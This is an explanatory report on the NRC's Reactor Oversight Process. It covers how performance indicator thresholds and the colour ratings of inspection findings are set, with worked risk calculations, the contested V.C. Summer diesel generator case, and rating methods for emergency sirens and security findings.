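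The staff based the Yellow and Red thresholds on risk where they could. For scrams, analysts used the results of 25 plant risk models to find the rate that would raise core damage frequency by 10⁻⁵ per year, which became the Yellow threshold, and the rate that would raise it by 10⁻⁴ per year, which became the Red threshold. For some other indicators, even large changes hardly affected the models' results, so the staff used licence limits or professional judgement instead.

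White therefore means different things for different indicators. A White MSPI means the estimated core damage frequency has risen by more than 10⁻⁶ per year, while a White scram rate means the plant has had more scrams than about 95% of plants had in the 1990s. For the scram threshold, the staff checked only that the risk increase would be below 10⁻⁵. Yet the NRC gives both indicators the same weight when it decides its response. This fits poorly with the original promise that crossing a threshold would mean the same thing whatever the evidence.

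The threshold for emergency drills has the weakest basis. The staff assumed that each exercise between 1994 and 1997 had offered ten chances to make a correct decision, and that inspectors had recorded every significant failure. On those assumptions, plants failed 51 of 1,410 chances, a success rate of 96%. The staff took the square root of the success rate, about 9.7 percentage points, as the standard deviation. They subtracted it from the success rate and rounded the result up to 90%. The NRC concedes that the method may not be mathematically rigorous. The standard formula gives a standard deviation of less than 2 points for the 120 or so decisions that the staff expected a plant to make in two years. The 90% threshold allows a plant to fail nearly three times as often as the average plant of the 1990s and still be Green.

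### Slow, self-reported and open to dispute

Most indicators cover a full year, the drill indicators cover two years, and the MSPI covers three, so they react slowly. If the four scrams in the example all happened between January and March, the indicator would stay White in every report for that year, even if the licensee fixed the cause by April. When a good plant starts to decline, the indicators also take a while to show it, because they still include its earlier good quarters.

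The NRC regards unplanned power changes and functional failures as early signs of more serious problems. When it tested the proposed indicators on plants it had already judged, these two matched its judgements best, though neither has a risk-based threshold. Other indicators often missed poor performance. For example, only four of the 11 sites that the NRC and the industry considered poor at controlling radioactive releases would have turned White.

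Even a good set of indicators covers only what the plant measures. The leakage indicator, for instance, counts only "identified" leakage, whose source the licensee knows. The indicators for Davis-Besse, one of the "average" plants in the NRC's test, showed no sign of the corrosion that by early 2002 had eaten through the steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner liner.

Licensees have reasons to manage the numbers because they produce them. A power reduction counts as unplanned only if it starts within 72 hours of discovering a problem, so a licensee that can safely wait three days avoids the count. The industry raised a more serious worry that counting manual scrams against the plant might make operators hesitate to shut down a reactor when they need to. The NRC tested a replacement indicator for six months, found that it would probably miss some scrams, and kept the original.

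The staff tried to put the incentive to good use in emergency preparedness. Suppose a plant gets 89 of 100 drill decisions right, which is a White result. If it holds extra drills and gets all 20 additional decisions right, its score rises to 109 out of 120, or 91%, and it returns to Green. Some NRC staff thought this made the number less meaningful, but the designers concluded that they wanted plants to practice more. They also saw that a licensee could coach one team through rehearsals and report only that team's results, so they added the indicator for participation. A drill counts towards participation only if its results also count towards the success rate.

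Licensees and the NRC regularly disagree about the definitions. A licensee that disputes what counts can submit a formal question, which the two sides discuss at public meetings. They dealt with more than 50 between 2013 and September 2024, according to NEI (2024). In one recent case, an event at the Hatch plant in Georgia cut power by slightly less than the 20% that counts as a power change. Operators then held the reactor at between about 78% and 82% of full power, partly to allow for xenon, a by-product of fission that absorbs neutrons and makes power drift. *Summary of the Reactor Oversight Process Bi-Monthly Public Meeting* (Benney, 2026) records the industry's position that this later drift should not count towards the 20%. Such a case matters little for safety, but any fixed threshold gives a licensee close to it a reason to dispute what counts.

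### When nearly every plant is Green

The NRC found that the average number of indicators above Green each year was 86% lower in 2015–2024 than in 2000–2014. Every indicator above Green in the later period involved a type of plant upset that inspectors follow up individually anyway. By that account, the indicators for barriers, drills and radiation stayed Green at every plant for ten years.

Much of this must be real improvement, since scrams and accident precursors also fell. But the thresholds still mostly reflect what was unusual in the 1990s. A plant whose scram rate triples from 1 to 3 has clearly got worse, but its indicator stays Green. The NRC could tighten the thresholds, as it did for several indicators in March 2000. However, if it kept resetting them so that one plant in 20 always fell outside, it would give extra attention to plants that might be safe. The thresholds are better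 at showing when the NRC should step in, which is their purpose, than at ranking plants or revealing an early decline.

### The redesign that the NRC dropped

In 2025 the NRC set out to design a better set of indicators and then cut inspections in the areas they covered. *Summary of the Performance Indicator Public Workshop Held on June 5, 2025* (Geary, 2025) reports that staff suggested setting new thresholds, building new indicators from data that companies already collect, and using some indicators only to guide inspections, with no direct effect on a plant's rating.

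Industry representatives agreed that 25 years of data could make the indicators more risk-informed. But they warned that reusing figures they already send to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's own safety body, would create work, because data for the NRC need stricter checking. They also said the NRC already had enough plant data to guide its inspections without new indicators. NRC staff noted that verifying new indicators could also take inspectors more time. By July the staff had concluded that a wholesale revision would not bring the expected benefits, and turned to the inspection programme. They planned to review individual indicators case by case from January 2026.

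The objections about cost were reasonable, but dropping the redesign removed part of the original reason for cutting inspections. The NRC cut them anyway, without the better indicators that were supposed to come first.

In April 2026 the industry, through NEI, proposed dropping both the MSPI and the count of scrams with complications. *Reactor Oversight Process Whitepaper* (Riti, 2026) argues against counting complicated scrams separately because each one is already in the main scram count and already leads to an inspection. It adds that the indicator's threshold has no basis in risk, and that four of the eight formal questions submitted since 2022 were about its definition.

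The two indicators overlap less than this suggests. Two complicated scrams in 8,000 hours turn the complicated-scram indicator White, but give a main scram rate of only 1.75, well inside Green. An inspection might not catch what the indicator does, because inspectors can issue a finding only if they identify a performance deficiency, while the indicator counts the scram regardless of fault. When the NRC developed the indicator, it also picked up every scram-related accident precursor in the test data that had enough information. The NRC's *ROP Task Force FAQ/Whitepaper Log* (2026) listed both proposals as under review on 23 April.

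### The end of separate verification

Until July 2026, inspectors checked the licensees' figures under a dedicated procedure. The staff argued for ending it because it had produced very few findings or violations. Most of those concerned how licensees had validated or reported data, and very few changed an indicator's colour in a way that affected the NRC's response. Inspectors also told the staff that the work took more time than its safety value justified. Inspectors now check the figures during problem-resolution inspections and the resident inspectors' daily rounds. They verify the emergency preparedness figures every two years.

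The argument for keeping the procedure is that the NRC designed the ROP's baseline inspection programme partly to verify the indicators independently. The staff who proposed the change still called verification fundamental. The error rate may also be low because licensees knew that inspectors would check and so took care. The record cannot show how accurate the figures would be without that check.

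The risk differs between indicators. A licensee could hardly hide a scram from resident inspectors, who work at the site. Drill scores and hours of unavailability depend much more on the licensee's own records and judgement. Inspectors now have more freedom to decide which figures to check. If they spend their time on obvious events such as scrams, errors in drill scores and unavailability hours could last longer.

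## Rating a finding by its effect on the risk of core damage

A performance indicator gets its colour as soon as the licensee reports a number, but an inspection finding doesn't come with a number. When a finding concerns the equipment that protects the reactor core, the NRC estimates how much the deficiency raised the plant's core damage frequency (CDF), and the size of the increase normally sets the colour. Most findings skip this calculation because a short list of screening questions shows that they are Green. For the rest, a risk analyst produces an estimate, a panel of managers gives the finding a preliminary colour, and the licensee can contest it.

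### Screening questions

The inspector starts by answering yes-or-no questions for the affected cornerstone. According to the NRC's *Technical Basis for Significance Determination Process* (2021), a finding should be rated Green at this stage only when there is high confidence that its significance is very low. For safety systems with two or more duplicate sets of equipment, called trains, one question is whether a train lost the function that the PRA relies on for longer than the licence allows. The licence permits short outages so that a plant can repair a pump without shutting down.

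Suppose the steam-driven pump with the incomplete maintenance procedure was inoperable for longer than its permitted outage time. The inspector then cannot rate the finding Green and passes it to a senior reactor analyst for a "detailed risk evaluation".

The process originally had a stage in between. Under the NRC's *Significance Determination of Reactor Inspection Findings for At-Power Situations* (2000), inspectors filled in worksheets for their own plant to get an approximate colour, and an analyst confirmed anything above Green. For most reactor findings, the analyst now works directly with the NRC's computer model of the plant. An experienced inspector needs 18 to 24 months of training to do this independently, and the NRC warns that people without that training tend to treat the model as a "black box" and trust results they do not understand.

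### The thresholds for each colour

The analyst estimates the increase in CDF and, where it matters, the increase in the large early release frequency (LERF). The NRC sets these thresholds, in events per reactor-year:

| Colour | ΔCDF | ΔLERF | Meaning in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Up to 10⁻⁶ | Up to 10⁻⁷ | Performance is acceptable and risk is normal |
| White | Above 10⁻⁶, up to 10⁻⁵ | Above 10⁻⁷, up to 10⁻⁶ | Performance is acceptable but risk is outside the normal range |
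| Yellow | Above 10⁻⁵, up to 10⁻⁴ | Above 10⁻⁶, up to 10⁻⁵ | Performance is still acceptable, with a significant loss of safety margin |
| Red | Above 10⁻⁴ | Above 10⁻⁵ | The loss of safety margin may be unacceptable |

If the two measures give different colours, the more serious one applies. The LERF thresholds are ten times stricter because a large early release could kill people who live close to the plant before they can leave. A fault that adds 5 × 10⁻⁶ per year to the CDF is White by that measure. If more than a fifth of the additional accidents would also cause a large early release, the ΔLERF exceeds 10⁻⁶ per year and the finding becomes Yellow.

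Under the NRC's *Containment Integrity Significance Determination Process* (2026), analysts can skip the LERF check when the ΔCDF is below 10⁻⁷. A fault in the containment building alone may not change the CDF, so the simplified method for these faults starts from an assumed CDF for the reactor type. Neither CDF nor LERF covers cancers that appear years later or the total radiation dose to the population.

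### Calculating the increase

The formula is:

**ΔCDF = (CDF with the fault − baseline CDF) × exposure time in years**

Take a second constructed plant, with more backup equipment than the one in the earlier sections. Its baseline CDF is 2 × 10⁻⁵ per year, or 2 in 100,000. With its steam-driven pump out of action the CDF is 8 × 10⁻⁵, so the difference is 6 × 10⁻⁵ per year. The result depends on how long the pump was unable to run:

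| Exposure time | Calculation | ΔCDF per year | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 6 × 10⁻⁵ × 5/365 | 8.2 × 10⁻⁷ | Green |
| 30 days | 6 × 10⁻⁵ × 30/365 | 4.9 × 10⁻⁶ | White |
| 90 days | 6 × 10⁻⁵ × 90/365 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | Yellow |

The formula comes from an average over the year. In the 30-day case the plant spent 30 days at 8 × 10⁻⁵ and 335 days at 2 × 10⁻⁵, which averages 2.49 × 10⁻⁵. Subtracting the baseline leaves 4.9 × 10⁻⁶. (The formula printed in the 2021 technical basis multiplies both terms by the exposure fraction. This is evidently a slip, since the accompanying text describes the average used here.)

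The plant ran at four times its normal risk for those 30 days, but the calculation spreads the excess over a year because it treats a deficiency as a lasting increase in risk. The NRC's *Significance Determination Process Basis Document* (2006) assumes that even a short-lived fault reflects an underlying weakness that would cause similar faults at the same rate if nobody corrected it.

### Why licensees contest the assumptions

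Exposure time is often hard to establish because nobody saw the equipment fail. The NRC counts the whole period in which the equipment could not do the job that the PRA assumes, including the time spent on repairs. In the constructed case, mechanics overhauled the pump six weeks before it failed its test. If the overhaul left it unable to start, the exposure is 42 days and the finding is White. If the licensee can show that the pump ran properly five days before the failed test, and repairs took only hours, the finding is Green. The finding is Green for up to 6 days of exposure, White from 7 to 60 days, and becomes Yellow at 61.

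Operators might also have been able to start the pump themselves in a real emergency. Suppose someone in this example could have gone to the pump and tried to start it in time by adjusting its steam valve by hand. If this attempt would fail 1 time in 10, only a tenth of the additional risk remains.

| Exposure time | No recovery possible | Recovery fails 1 time in 4 | Recovery fails 1 time in 10 |
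|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 8.2 × 10⁻⁷, Green | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷, Green | 8.2 × 10⁻⁸, Green |
| 30 days | 4.9 × 10⁻⁶, White | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶, White | 4.9 × 10⁻⁷, Green |
| 90 days | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, Yellow | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶, White | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶, White |

A licensee facing a Yellow finding therefore has good reason to argue about how quickly a worker could have reached a valve. Such arguments are hard to settle because plants have very few real emergencies from which to measure how often people fail. In 2000 the NRC acknowledged that experts did not generally agree on which method to use for estimating human error. Inspectors could credit a recovery action in their worksheets only if it met five conditions.

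One case depended almost entirely on a rule about human error. In April 2013 the Nine Mile Point 1 reactor in New York was shut down for refuelling when a contractor opened the wrong electrical cabinet and cut the power to some controls. Operators followed a poor procedure to restore the power, which shut off the pump cooling the reactor. They restarted cooling about half an hour later, while the water was still well below boiling. In the analysis attached to the NRC's *Nine Mile Point Nuclear Station, Units 1 and 2* (2013), the chance that operators would fail to restore cooling was 4.2 in 10,000, and the chance that they would fail to add water was 4 in 100,000. If the two errors were independent, the chance of both would be about 1.7 in 100 million.

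NRC guidance set a minimum of one in a million for the combined probability of several human errors, because people who have misread a situation once may well misread it again, even if an analyst cannot say why. The minimum raised the probability for this pair of errors about sixtyfold. The resulting estimates were around 10⁻⁶ for core damage and 10⁻⁷ for a large early release, both at the boundary between Green and White. The NRC gave the finding a preliminary rating of "greater than Green" and invited the licensee to comment on the minimum, among other things.

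The floor is a sensible guard against false precision, but it was set by convention rather than measured, and it can decide the colour of a finding near a threshold.

### Why the NRC rates the deficiency and not the event

A finding's colour reflects how much the licensee's poor work raised the risk of core damage from all the accidents that could have started while the fault lasted. The NRC separately assesses how close a plant came to an accident during a particular event when it decides whether to send a special inspection team. For that assessment, analysts estimate how likely core damage was at that moment, given everything that was out of order.

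Suppose a bad procedure has disabled a pump, a valve elsewhere has failed by chance, and a diesel generator is out for planned maintenance. The plant may be in real danger if it loses outside power while all three are out. Only the pump counts towards the finding's colour, and the analyst gives the valve and the diesel their normal chances of being unavailable. The NRC reasoned in 2006 that a licensee should not get a worse rating because it happened to be doing proper maintenance at the time. Before the ROP, enforcement staff typically treated such coincidences as making a violation worse.

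This keeps luck out of the rating, but the NRC applies the same rule when two separate deficiencies overlap, and there the reasoning is weaker. In the simple constructed plant of the earlier sections, outside power fails 0.02 times a year, the diesels fail 1 time in 100 and the steam-driven pump fails 1 time in 20. Suppose unrelated deficiencies disable the diesels and the pump on the same day:

| What the analyst counts | ΔCDF for one day | Colour |
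|---|---|---|
| Pump only | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | Green |
| Diesels only | 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ | White |
| Both together | 5.5 × 10⁻⁵ | Yellow |

The plant gets one Green and one White, although its poor work created a Yellow level of risk. The NRC knows that overlapping faults can create more risk than the sum of their separate risks. It relies on the Action Matrix to combine the separate colours, and managers can depart from the matrix if the result looks too mild. When both faults have the same direct cause, the analyst counts them together, so the rating reflects their combined risk.

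When the deficiency caused the event, the analyst uses a different calculation. If a worker's mistake cut off outside power at the simple plant, the analyst would set the frequency of that event to 1, because it happened, and calculate the resulting chance of core damage. The diesels fail 1 time in 100 and the pump 1 time in 20, so that chance is 5 in 10,000, which is Red. A real plant would have more ways to recover. The NRC analysed the loss of cooling at Nine Mile Point this way.

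### From the analyst's estimate to a final colour

If a finding does not screen as Green, a group of managers called the Inspection Finding Review Board normally meets before the analysis is complete. They agree on what the licensee did wrong, which rule it may have broken and how long the evaluation should take. The manager who chairs the board becomes the NRC's sole spokesperson to the licensee's management on the case.

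The analyst then completes the estimate, and another qualified analyst has at least five working days to review it. The reviewer checks the main assumptions, the treatment of uncertainty and consistency with similar cases. The NRC's *Significance and Enforcement Review Panel (SERP) Process* (2024) notes that inspection findings vary so much that analysts often need "skill of the craft" as well as standard methods.

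The Significance and Enforcement Review Panel sets the colour. Its four voting members represent the office that made the finding, the division that runs the ROP, the headquarters specialists in the subject, and the Office of Enforcement. All four vote on both the colour and the penalty for any violation. The NRC kept these four roles in its April 2026 edition of the procedure.

The panel must reach consensus, which means that every member can at least generally accept the result. The head of the ROP division, or a stand-in, decides whether it has done so, although that division also has one of the votes. If the members cannot agree, they exchange one-page statements and meet again, usually within two weeks. If they still disagree, the dispute goes to more senior managers. When all four members already agree on White and the case raises nothing new, they can settle the preliminary colour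 by email.

If the panel decides on Green, the decision is final. Otherwise the NRC sends the licensee a letter with the preliminary colour and the reasons for it. When missing information could move the result across several thresholds, the panel can choose "greater than Green" instead of a colour, and the NRC must then state in the letter what information would help.

The licensee has 10 days to say how it will respond and 40 days to do so. It can reply in writing or ask for a regulatory conference, a meeting where it presents its own facts and calculations. The public may watch but not take part, but conferences on security findings are closed. From this point, new arguments have to go through the conference or the official record instead of informal calls between analysts.

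The NRC does not regard this process as a negotiation. It says its staff must explain their assumptions and consider what the licensee provides, but do not need "proof" of every assumption. If they reject the licensee's arguments, they must explain why in the final letter. Headquarters must agree to every final letter for a Yellow or Red finding.

A licensee that still disagrees can appeal within the agency, but only if it replied to the preliminary letter. If it did not reply, a preliminary White, Yellow or Red becomes final. According to the NRC's 2006 description, a licensee had to show that the staff had ignored relevant information or had not followed the process, and could not appeal simply because it disagreed with the staff's judgement. The conference or written reply is therefore the licensee's main chance to change the colour.

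### A contested case: the diesel generator at V.C. Summer

On 2 November 2022, Dominion Energy was running a 24-hour test of an emergency diesel generator at its V.C. Summer plant in South Carolina. After two and a half hours, a fuel pipe began leaking at one drop a minute, according to Dominion Energy (2023). Operators stopped the engine three and a half hours later, when the leak had reached 4,000 drops a minute.

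Inspectors found that pipes and fittings in the same fuel system had cracked in 2003, 2014 and 2020. Dominion had replaced the broken parts each time. The performance deficiency was its failure to recognise and correct the underlying weakness in the design.

The NRC's *Virgil C. Summer Nuclear Station* (2023) contains the analyst's full calculation. The analyst did not know when the crack had started, but assumed that it grew only while the engine was running. The analyst therefore worked back through the engine's running hours and arrived at an exposure time of 162 days, from 24 May until the repair. The calculation also allowed for the hours the generator could have run before failing, which were 19 at the start of the period and 9 at the end. The 9 hours consist of the 6 hours of the test and 3 more that the analyst thought the pipe would have lasted.

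The result was a ΔCDF of 2.9 × 10⁻⁵, well inside Yellow. Fires accounted for about 96% of it. In a typical sequence, a fire cuts off the normal power supply and the second diesel generator is unavailable. Operators then fail both to connect a backup line from a nearby hydroelectric station and to control a steam-driven pump after its batteries run down.

Dominion's own risk model used different figures for the two operator failures:

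| Operator failure | NRC's figure | Dominion's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Failing to connect the backup power line | 4.4% | 7.4% |
| Failing to control the steam-driven pump after the batteries run down | 30% | 1.6% |

The analyst ran the calculation again with different assumptions:

| Change | ΔCDF per year |
|---|---|
| None (best estimate) | 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Ignore the hours the generator could have run | 4.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
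| Double the chance of failing to connect the backup line | 5.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Give no credit for portable emergency equipment | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Use Dominion's figures for operator failures and some fire effects | 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ |

Every version was Yellow. Dominion's early estimates were also in the low 10⁻⁵ range, so the two sides agreed on the colour at this stage. On 4 October 2023 the NRC took the rare step of issuing a preliminary Yellow. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the nuclear safety expert David Lochbaum had counted only seven such ratings since 2009.

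Even a damaged generator would run for some hours and help remove heat from the core. Dominion had one analysis left to finish, on whether this would give operators enough time to bring in the portable equipment. The NRC's analyst had noted that crediting the equipment in the main fire sequences could lower the estimate.

Joglar's (2023) 263-page evaluation for Dominion, *VC Summer A EDG 2022 Significance Determination*, is dated 13 days after the NRC's letter. Dominion planned to present its information at a regulatory conference in November. On 28 December the NRC (2023) announced a final rating of White.

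Newsday reported that Dominion had shown the generator could run for six hours in an emergency. The NRC's first estimate had already assumed at least nine hours, so the change probably came from what operators could do in those hours. The estimate had to fall by about two-thirds to justify a White rating on the numbers alone.

The analyst's four alternative runs each changed one group of assumptions, and all of them raised the estimate, so they did not show that it could fall that far. The analyst also judged that halving the chance of failing to connect the backup line would leave the finding Yellow, but did not calculate the combination that Dominion was working on. Tests that all give the same colour are weak evidence for it if none of them covers the disputed assumption.

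Dominion said that this was the first fuel leak in 40 years to disable one of its emergency generators. A leader of a watchdog group argued that the problem had lasted long enough to deserve the more serious rating. Both points have some merit. The generator could probably have run for several hours, but the cracks went back almost 20 years. The calculation covers only the last 162 days, so a licensee that has ignored a warning for two decades can get the same colour as one that missed it for half a year.

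In the ROP's first year, a finding about the same plant's steam-driven emergency feedwater system also went from a preliminary Yellow to a final White, according to the NRC's *Final Significance Determination for a White Finding and Notice of Violation* (2000). In 2026, the NRC proposed a White finding for poor maintenance of the steam-driven pump. Dominion replied with its own evaluation of a pump test, in a letter that the NRC published. The NRC still made the White rating final on 29 June, according to NukeWorker's *NRC issues white safety finding to V.C. Summer* (2026).

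Three cases at one plant are too few to show how often licensees succeed. But the procedure gives them an advantage, because nobody has a formal role in arguing for a more serious colour. Licensees have their own risk models and can hire consultants. Members of the public can only observe, and since the September 2001 attacks the NRC has restricted access to the plant-specific models they would need to check the figures. A licensee knows its plant best, so a correction in its favour may well be right, but an error in its favour is less likely to come to light than one against it.

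### Uncertainty near a threshold

The NRC made each colour band cover a factor of ten partly to allow for uncertainty. An estimate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ could be off by a factor of two or three in either direction and the finding would still be White. The wide bands do not help when the estimate is near an edge, since at 9 × 10⁻⁶ a 20% error can change the finding from White to Yellow.

Because the process is risk-informed, the panel can also consider things that the model leaves out, and its members may weigh them differently. The NRC requires them to justify and record any departure from the normal rules, and a departure may not set a new threshold or a precedent for later cases. Analysts should use realistic assumptions and not choose pessimistic ones merely because they are unsure, since several pessimistic assumptions together could produce a colour that nobody could justify.

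Better data might settle some of these disputes, but the NRC limits how long it will wait for it. It decides on the "best available information", which it defines as information that is accessible, applicable and ready to use at the time of the review, so a licensee cannot delay a decision indefinitely by promising another study.

The NRC justifies this on the grounds that the licensee has usually fixed the past fault already, so the colour mainly determines how much more inspection the plant needs. The staff can therefore accept more uncertainty in a rating than when they license a change that would affect a plant for the rest of its life. They have also found that further analysis often takes more resources than the resulting difference in inspection justifies. Under the 2006 rules, if later information showed that a rating was wrong, the NRC could correct it from then on.

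### Delay, and what reviews changed

The NRC aims to send the final letter within 255 days of identifying the issue. In 2006 the goal was 90 days, but that was counted from the inspection report that listed the finding as needing further review, so the larger number does not necessarily mean that the process became slower. Both periods are long for a system that updates its plant ratings every quarter.

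In 2005 the agency listed the main causes of delay as complex issues, missing evaluation tools, lack of expertise and findings of high significance. It also makes allowance for complex or potentially very serious findings when it tracks its 255-day goal. This is reasonable for the analysts, but the process may therefore be slowest for the findings that most need a prompt response.

According to the procedure's published revision history, an independent assessment of the ROP and a study of the rating process led the NRC to make significant changes to the process in 2015. In 2018, after a further review of how well it was resolving findings, the NRC created the Inspection Finding Review Board and wrote down definitions of timeliness and "best available information". The 255-day measure followed in 2020. These changes dealt mostly with management and delay. They gave the staff better reasons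 to stop arguing over an assumption but did not give them a better way to find out whether it was true.

The V.C. Summer case came after all of them. The NRC sent its preliminary letter 336 days after the generator failed and issued the final rating after 421 days. A plant can therefore operate for many months after a failure before anyone outside the NRC and the licensee knows how serious the NRC considers it. These figures do not show that the NRC missed its goal, because it counts from the date it identified the issue, which can be later than the failure.

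## Rating a finding when no risk figure can be computed

The NRC can use the core damage calculation to rate faults in the equipment that protects the reactor, but not to rate a licensee's failure to ship radioactive waste in the right container, maintain its warning sirens or lock a security door. Such problems fall under four of the seven cornerstones: emergency preparedness, security, public radiation safety and occupational radiation safety. The NRC rates them in the same four colours, but it uses dose limits, tables of examples and flow charts instead of a frequency. Because all the colours go into the same Action Matrix, a White for failed sirens should mean much the same as a White for a broken pump.

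### Dose limits for the public

Public radiation safety is the simplest case because the licensee can usually calculate the harm itself, which is the radiation dose that someone outside the plant received. Dose is measured in rem, and a person in the United States gets about 0.3 rem a year from natural sources. The thresholds below come from a draft of the NRC's *Public Radiation Safety Significance Determination Process* that predates an August 2026 revision.

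| Colour | Routine release of radioactive water or gas | Package that leaks in transit (weaker types) |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Within the plant's design targets and the federal environmental standard | No contents lost, or no dose from the lightest type |
| White | Above those levels, up to 0.1 rem | Up to 0.025 rem |
| Yellow | Above 0.1 rem, up to 0.5 rem | Above 0.025 rem, up to 0.1 rem |
| Red | Above 0.5 rem | Above 0.1 rem |

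The Yellow band for releases starts at 0.1 rem because that is the legal limit on yearly dose to a member of the public. If a licensee loses control of radioactive material, the finding becomes White at 0.005 rem, and the Yellow and Red thresholds are the same as for releases.

The same dose can get different colours even within this one cornerstone. A dose of 0.2 rem is Yellow if it came from a release and Red if it came from a leaking package. For the strongest packages, which carry the most radioactive loads, the colour does not depend on the dose. A breach is Yellow even if nothing escapes, and Red if something does. The NRC is rating a failed barrier in these cases, much as it does in reactor safety.

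Some findings concern a licensee's failure to measure something. A licensee that lacks the data to calculate the dose from a release receives a White finding, whether or not anyone was exposed. Faults in monitoring the surrounding environment are always Green, because that monitoring only checks the plant's controls on releases.

In August 2026 the NRC changed the ratings for releases and for transport findings that involve public doses, so the table shows the method but may not show today's limits. In response to an executive order, it also removed references to keeping doses "as low as is reasonably achievable". For workers' exposure, the NRC stopped treating a "substantial potential for overexposure" as grounds for a rating above Green, and that potential now only makes a deficiency more than minor. The NRC therefore treats a near miss as less serious than it did before, although the danger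 to the worker is the same.

### Emergency plans: which function would fail

An emergency plan matters only once an accident is under way. According to the NRC's *Technical Basis for the Emergency Preparedness Significance Determination Process* (2026), staff therefore rate a fault in the plan as if the accident had happened, regardless of its probability. The NRC requires emergency planning as a matter of prudence, in case the design or the operators fail in unexpected ways. If the agency discounted faults in the plan by the estimated chance of an accident, it would be relying on an estimate whose errors the plan is meant to guard against.

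Federal rules set 16 emergency planning standards. Under the NRC's *Emergency Preparedness Significance Determination Process* (2026), in force since 18 May, four functions count most: classifying the emergency, notifying officials and the public, estimating radioactive releases, and recommending protective actions such as evacuation. If the licensee could not perform one of these in an emergency, the finding is normally Yellow. If the licensee could perform it, but late or less well, the finding is White.

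If a licensee has set an alarm level wrongly, so that its staff would not declare the most serious class of emergency after a particular kind of accident, the finding is Yellow. It drops to White if the staff would still make the right declaration late, using another instrument, and to Green if that instrument would let them make it in time.

Faults in staffing or emergency facilities can be White if they degrade one of the four main functions and Yellow if they disable one. The other ten standards cover supporting matters, such as medical care and public information. Failure to meet one of these standards is normally Green at most, and a partial weakness is minor. For example, a licensee gets a Green if it has no agreement with any suitable hospital or ambulance service to treat contaminated casualties.

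Failures during a real emergency generally rate higher, and the colour depends on how serious the emergency was. Overreacting can also lead to a finding, since evacuations carry their own risks. If a licensee declares too high a class of emergency and officials evacuate the public as a result, the finding may be Yellow.

The NRC does not treat mistakes in drills as performance deficiencies if the licensee notices and corrects them, because penalising them would discourage licensees from looking for them. Failing to notice a mistake is a deficiency, and the finding is White if the licensee's own review of a full-scale exercise misses a mistake that should have counted as a failure in the drill indicator. This gives the licensee a reason to score its drills honestly.

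The NRC's *Change Notice 26-022* (2026) describes the May revision as a new baseline that clarifies the significance levels, improves consistency and adds guidance on estimating releases. Inspectors must now weigh any mitigating factors before choosing a colour, and discuss every potential rating above Green with headquarters. The revised text explains that the ten supporting standards need no distinction between White and Green because they have no direct effect on public risk. One heading still pairs the loss of a supporting function with White, which suggests that such losses used to be rated higher than they are now.

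### A constructed finding: thirty silent sirens

Suppose a plant maintains 100 warning sirens in the ten-mile zone around it. On 1 March a routine test shows that 30 of them do not respond. The maintenance procedure does not tell anyone to review the results, so the report goes into a file. An NRC inspector reads it on 10 June, and the licensee finishes the repairs on 20 June. The inspector rates the finding as follows:

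1. **Identify the deficiency.** The licensee had taken on the maintenance of the sirens and could have foreseen that someone needed to read the test results. No real emergency occurred, so this is a fault in preparedness.
2. **Find the function.** Sirens belong to the notification standard, one of the four functions that count most.
3. **Fix the start date.** The NRC counts from when the licensee "knew or should have known". The test report was the first missed opportunity, so the outage lasted from 1 March to 20 June, or 111 days.
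4. **Compare with the examples.** The procedure gives these thresholds for sirens that are out of service because of poor testing or maintenance:

| Colour | Whole system out | Part of the system out |
|---|---|---|
| White | 25 days | Over 48% for 45 days, over 24% for 90 days, or over 12% for six months |
| Yellow | 35 days | Over 80% for 45 days, over 40% for 90 days, or over 20% for six months |

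5. **Consider mitigating factors.** The county could send police cars with loudspeakers, but only if officials knew which sirens were silent, and nobody had told them. The inspector gives no credit for this backup.

With 30% of the sirens out for more than 90 days, the finding is White. Small changes to the facts would alter the result:

| Change | Outage | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% for 111 days | White |
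| The licensee had no earlier chance to notice, so the count starts on 10 June | 30% for 10 days | Green at most |
| 45 sirens fail instead of 30 | 45% for 111 days | Yellow |
| Repairs take until mid-September | 30% for more than six months | Yellow |

The NRC included such time limits and percentages to make ratings more objective and consistent, and staff can depart from them only if the review panel agrees. In this case the rule does that for everything except the start date and the backup. The licensee would probably object mainly to those two points, as licensees do to exposure time and recovery actions in reactor safety.

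### Security: the fault an attacker could use

Security has no agreed risk figure because the NRC cannot estimate how often attackers would strike or how often guards would fail. *Recommended Revisions to the Baseline Security Significance Determination Process* (King, 2025) explains that the alternative, assuming that an attack is certain, would be inaccurate and far too pessimistic. King was the agency's acting head of operations, and his paper to the commissioners is usually cited as SECY-25-0087.

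The NRC issued its first procedure for rating security findings in April 2000 and replaced it with an interim version ten months later. According to the revision history in the NRC's *Security Significance Determination Process for Power Reactors* (2026), the agency had found the original "incompatible with assessing the significance of inspection findings." The public can now read the main procedures, including the one for cybersecurity, which was for official use only until the NRC's *Change Notice 26-021* (2026) made it public. But conferences on individual cases remain closed, so outsiders can't see how the NRC applies the procedures.

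At the time of King's paper, inspectors rated many physical security findings with worksheets that listed the parts of the security programme a fault had affected. A separate list of selected events, the "significance screen", produced most of the ratings above Green. NRC staff told a public meeting in 2025 that inspectors found these tools too complex and open to interpretation.

Two cases from 2022 prompted the revision. In the first, a member of the public walked into a plant's protected area through an unlocked door, and guards detected the intruder at once. Some staff counted related failings and rated the finding White, while others counted only the unlocked door and rated it Green. In the second, an inspector found a gap in the natural terrain that was supposed to stop a vehicle bomb, and the initial rating was White. Both findings ended up Green after much staff work and, in the second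 case, help from contractors. King thought the final colours were correct but the effort was out of proportion.

The proposed replacement asks how likely an attacker would be to discover and use the fault, and how much it would weaken the plant's defences:

| Effect on the defences | Level I: hard to exploit | Level II | Level III: easy to exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Green | Green | Green |
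| Medium | Green | Green | White |
| High | Green | White | Yellow |

The level depends on how long the fault lasted, how easily someone could observe it, and whether it was a one-off human error or part of the plant's normal procedures. A fault written into a procedure generally scores higher because an attacker can predict it. If several criteria apply, the inspector averages their levels. For the effect on the defences, the inspector instead uses the most serious one that applies.

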